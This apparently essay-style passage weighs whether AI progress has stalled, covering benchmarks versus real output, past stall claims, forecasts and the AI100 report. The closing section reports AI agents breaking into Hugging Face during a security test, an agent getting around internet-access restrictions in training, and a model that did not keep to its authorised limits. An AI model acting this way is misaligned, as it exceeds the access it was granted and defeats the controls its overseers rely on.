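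The most famous claim came in November. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians consider it the greatest unsolved problem in their subject. A certain function equals zero at points that determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and the hypothesis states that all of these points lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

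Anthropic has the proof in Lean. According to Mowshowitz, it was first 17.4 million lines long, and the company then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No person could have read the first version, and even the second would take a specialist a very long time to read, but Lean can check both mechanically.

A successful check in Lean is much stronger evidence than an expert's first impression, provided that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms and that the statement it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis. An outsider with the files could test both conditions without reading the argument. Lean's standard library already defines the hypothesis in only a few lines, so it would be hard to hide the substitution of an easier statement.

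The accounts by Kahn and Mowshowitz establish that Anthropic reports such a proof, but not that anyone outside the company has rerun it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different, which is also on Mowshowitz's list. The two Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved with machine-checked proofs are a safer example of results tested by people outside the AI companies. These problems are far less spectacular than the Riemann Hypothesis, but no 1960s program or word-counting model could have solved either.

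Alpöge, a mathematician, chose the problem and worked with the model, and without a record of their work together it is hard to say how much the model could have done alone. That affects who deserves the credit, but if the proof is correct, Alpöge and the model together achieved something no mathematician had managed since 1859.

This result is fairly weak evidence for a common inference Kahn describes, that an AI able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis could probably also make large improvements to AI itself, though the inference may turn out to be true. A model searching for a proof can check whether each step is valid, but an AI researcher choosing between two experiments may have to wait months and spend a lot of money to learn which was better. Models still did badly on METR's tasks that required this kind of judgement.

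### Why useful output lags behind

A model can prove theorems and still make little difference to a company's output, partly because it speeds up only some of the company's work. Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write a feature and a colleague takes two to review it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the feature takes three hours instead of twelve. But if the review now takes four hours because nobody on the team knows the code from having written it, the total is five. Writing is then ten times as fast, but the team produces features only 2.4 times as fast.

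Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise the same possibility for science. They analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. If a biologist spends a third of the week reading and writing, and AI halves the time this takes, the biologist saves a sixth of the week, but growing cells in the laboratory takes as long as before. The scientists also spent time asking for clarification, checking or revision, which they did after about a third of their requests. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but METR's developers were also confident, so this expectation is weak evidence of a real speedup.

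Much ordinary work also begins without a clear task. Lee points out that people often have to find out what needs doing, that their goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Benchmark questions have none of these difficulties because their writers have removed them. An agent that could complete every well-described task might therefore still need people to define much of its work.

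Rare failures can wipe out the rest of the saving. If an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 99% of them right, ten customers receive the wrong amount. If the firm can't tell which ten, an employee must check all 1,000. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% may therefore save the firm almost nothing, but a small further gain, or a cheap way to spot doubtful cases, may then save nearly all the work. This is why Marcus is right to treat reliability as central. Usefulness can also stay flat for years and then rise suddenly for the same reason, even if the model improves steadily.

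Firms also need time to connect models to their own data, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and rearrange jobs. The National compares this to electricity, which was available long before factories were redesigned around many small motors. Its figures suggest that many organisations use AI, but only for a small share of their work. In 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but in almost every part, fewer than 10% used agents. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Even if it had doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would have risen by less than 6%.

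Use has grown quickly since then. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI, where several of these researchers work, says its products now have over a billion weekly users. These numbers are evidence that people find the tools worth trying, but they don't measure how often the tools complete the long tasks people request.

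The gap between tests and output is therefore strong evidence about how useful AI is now, and employers have good reason to care more about it than about any benchmark. It is much weaker evidence of a stall, because a stall is about change over time. If people get only a tenth of the benefit that tests suggest, and that fraction stays the same, the benefit still grows as fast as the scores. If human review is the bottleneck, output can stop growing while the models continue to improve. A stall in real work would show up as no difference between old and new models given the same work under the same conditions. METR's pilot made this comparison on one task, and the newer model nearly halved the time people needed.

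## What became of earlier announcements that progress had stalled?

When someone announces that AI has stalled, they also predict that the next models will be hardly any better. Anyone can check that prediction a year or so later if it is clear what had supposedly stalled. Few of the announcements since 2022 included a number or a date, so judging them requires first working out what the people who made them meant, which was usually less than the headlines suggested.

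### The wall of 2022

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus dated his first warning of a wall to 2012, but the version people remember is his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022). The essay is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and that diminishing returns were perhaps close. He accepted that larger models kept getting better at predicting words, but cited research in which they had begun to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed out that the relation between a model's size and its performance is only an observed pattern, which may not last.

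GPT-4 came out a year later and was much more capable than GPT-3, so the title was wrong as a forecast. Marcus's narrower point, that making models larger did little for their truthfulness, held up better. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. After pretraining alone, the larger GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement came when OpenAI trained the model further on people's judgements of its answers.

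His most striking evidence was a late 2021 contest at NetHack, a 1987 game that creates a new dungeon for each game played. A program that followed explicit rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. This was a good reason to doubt that deep learning had made such programs obsolete, but it couldn't show that deep learning had stopped improving, because that takes results from at least two dates.

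Marcus was right that unreliability would persist. He described giving GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, which GPT-3 continued by having the person drink it and die. Today's models are much less likely to make that mistake, but they still make things up. The United Nations University describes a recent test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief, on which even the best of 26 leading models had a hallucination rate of 22%. Documented AI incidents also rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, though wider use would produce more incidents even if models made mistakes at the same rate.

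Marcus also deserves some credit for his proposed remedy, combining neural networks with *symbol manipulation*, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. Today's agents run programs, use calculators and check proofs in Lean. But they use such software as a tool, and he wanted symbol manipulation to be part of how the system thinks.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes most of it, and people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived will judge that prediction differently. But he had also suggested that returns were already diminishing, and within a year GPT-4 provided evidence against that.

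### Disappointing training runs in 2024

In late 2024 the press reported that larger training runs were disappointing AI companies. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), which was written by Anthropic's Claude and is therefore a weak source by itself, summarizes the main reports. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and The Information reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, said that pretraining had levelled off and that the age of scaling was giving way to an "age of wonder and discovery".

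Sutskever was saying that one approach had reached its limits and that researchers were looking for the next one, not that AI had stalled. OpenAI had already found the next approach and used it in o1, its first reasoning model, which it released as a preview in September 2024.

The reports were largely right about pretraining, but wrong as a guide to whether AI would keep improving. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was the main exception to a nearly flat stretch in OpenAI's loss data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Much of the progress over that period came from training models to reason. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year after the reports.

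Results can keep improving even when the returns on computing diminish steeply, so it can be a mistake to conclude from those returns that progress has stalled. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how much a bigger computing budget alone would improve AI-written programs. Going from $10 million to $100 million would raise the share of working programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. But the record was already higher than any of these figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

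### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus called the new model overhyped and underwhelming. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than it already was.

People's disappointment with GPT-5 depended on what they compared it with. Its time horizon of 214 minutes was about sixty times GPT-4's, but less than twice that of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have looked like an enormous advance.

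The critics were right that GPT-5 was no breakthrough in pretraining, but "not much better than this" soon proved wrong as a forecast. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index.

By then the complaint had returned. After the release of GPT-5.5 in April, the blogger noamsmall (2026) argued in *The Great Intelligence Plateau* that progress felt "like running in sand", though AI had not halted. The blogger noted that several leading models were practically tied at about 94% on graduate-level science questions, that no company led on every test, and that new models no longer felt new to users.

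These observations were accurate, but they are poor evidence of a plateau. The science test was nearly saturated, so the models' scores could hardly differ. Rival companies can also stay level while all of them improve. And as users get used to a technology, each new model may excite them less even if it improves as much as earlier ones did. Within half a year of GPT-5.5's release, Astra scored nearly three times as high on Terminal-Bench Science as the model it replaced.

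PYMNTS's *AI Progress Shifts Beyond Raw Data and Computing Power* similarly treats flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains from scaling were slowing. But MMLU, too, was close to saturation. The article's claim that reasoning methods were taking over from sheer size is better supported.

Headlines can also exaggerate progress. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes AI capability as "accelerating, not plateauing" and reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose to near 100% in a year. This figure is relative to a human baseline and is not the share of problems solved.

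### Forecasts of rapid progress

Forecasts of rapid progress should be checked in the same way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Marcus opened his Nautilus essay with this forecast and noted that, six years later, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton had inferred from AI's success at reading images that it would succeed at the whole job, and the same inference makes benchmark scores misleading about real work.

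The best-known recent forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company has an AI that programs better than any person by March 2027, and AI then dramatically speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo and colleagues later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. This estimate is rough because the scenario's pace isn't constant.

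AI 2027 was also less confident about the date than its title suggests. It described 2027 as an especially likely year for these events, but gave more than even odds that they would come later.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since changed its mind again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update. According to the update's title, the *intelligence explosion*, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, now looks likely in 2027 after all. Such frequent revisions are a reason not to put much weight on any single date.

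Ajeya Cotra of METR had to raise a forecast within weeks of making it. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half of her year-end prediction with ten months to go.

She explains the mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her forecast started from a horizon of about five hours, and the result depended on which past growth rate she extended:

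| Period used for the growth rate | Doubling time | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to early 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had relied on the slowest rate because it was the one she remembered, and she concluded that the latest year's rate would have been a better guide. But in mid-2024, a forecast based on the latest year's rate would have shown almost no growth, since GPT-4o's horizon was barely longer than GPT-4's. Her revised guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, as METR's November update suggests, it would reach about 96 hours by then.

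The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts about AI, found a similar error in a larger group. It concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Those experts also expect AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century. That date may be too late for the same reason, but not necessarily. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and models have improved faster on tests than at such work.

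Forecasters seldom return to their own predictions like this. Benaich (2026) grades his predictions every year, as in *The State of AI Report 2026*, but the three past predictions he mentions when announcing that report all came true. Readers would also need to see his misses to judge how well he forecasts.

### The current case for a slowdown

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. It published its third report on 10 November 2026, and people described it in very different ways. Constantin (2026) emphasized the limits in the headline, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. A notice of the report in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

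Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, sets out the panel's twelve conclusions. The panel writes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints" and that progress is shifting toward reasoning and the compute that models use while answering. But it does not forecast a stall. Smith reports the panel's view that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising as the last five. According to Constantin, the panel thinks future advances will come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models.

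The worry about data is that larger models will need more good text than exists. News Anyway puts the supply of good public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens. By the rule Google DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a model with a trillion adjustable numbers needs about 20 trillion tokens, and one ten times as large needs about 200 trillion, four times the highest estimate. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* mentions projections that good human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

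Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, has also argued that model size matters less than it did. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outscored Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 22 times as many adjustable numbers. This result is a good argument against simply building larger models, but it is also evidence that methods were improving quickly.

The panel's claim about scaling would be wrong if companies kept getting much better base models mainly by adding text and compute. OpenAI's steep fall in loss during 2026 is some evidence of this, unless it was a one-off catch-up. Similar gains in 2027 and 2028 would be much harder to reconcile with the panel's view. The panel has reason to be careful about predicting limits. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford* describes a 2021 report, apparently the panel's previous edition, which predicted that AI would struggle with common-sense reasoning. Language models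 soon proved that wrong, and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the new panel, says that nobody foresaw their success.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of his arguments is that reinforcement learning was cheap when companies first used it to train reasoning models. If it accounts for 1% of training costs, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, using ten times as much makes the total five and a half times as large.

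Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, partly because factories that already made graphics chips for video games could switch to AI chips. Factories can make that switch only once, so this source of growth will eventually run out.

Ord would be wrong if the best models gained as much in 2027 and 2028 as they did in 2025 and 2026, on tests where scores can still rise. On Epoch's index, that would be a gain of about 14 points a year. "Appreciable" is vague, but a drop to 7 points a year would clearly count and a drop to 13 would not.

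In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), the French magazine Alliancy reports Yann LeCun's view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, because text leaves too much out. This view implies nothing about how fast language models will improve, so they could keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years without proving him wrong.

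One of LeCun's examples has already proved wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. But LeCun's wider argument doesn't depend on that example, and robots are a better test of it. UNU reports that robots still fail at nearly nine out of ten real household tasks.

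If a robot controlled by a language model could cook and clean in an unfamiliar home as well as a person, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. But it is hard to decide what counts as a language model, since companies already train their models on images and by trial and error. Unless LeCun defines the term beforehand, he can say that any system that succeeds is no longer just a language model.

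### Pauses chosen for safety

Ord's forecast could also come true because companies choose to slow down, which is unrelated to his argument. Dario Amodei called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman agreed.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. In July a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that it had also shelved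 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

To the public, a pause looks like a stall at first, because no new model appears and charts of released models stay flat. In a stall, a company's newest internal model is barely better than the last one despite a full effort, while a company that has paused could build or release a better one if it chose to. Independent evaluators can check for a stall by testing unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic, if companies let them. Plotting models by the date their training finished also helps, because a delayed release then leaves no gap in the chart.

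Outside checks matter because a company would rather call a disappointing model dangerous than weak. OpenAI's 2026 pauses don't look like such an excuse. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and GPT-6 Astra, released between the two pauses, was far ahead of its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of what Marcus wrote in 2022. He argued that deep learning was good enough where mistakes do little harm, but not where they do serious harm. An agent that ignores its limits is unreliable in this way, and a more capable agent can cause more damage.
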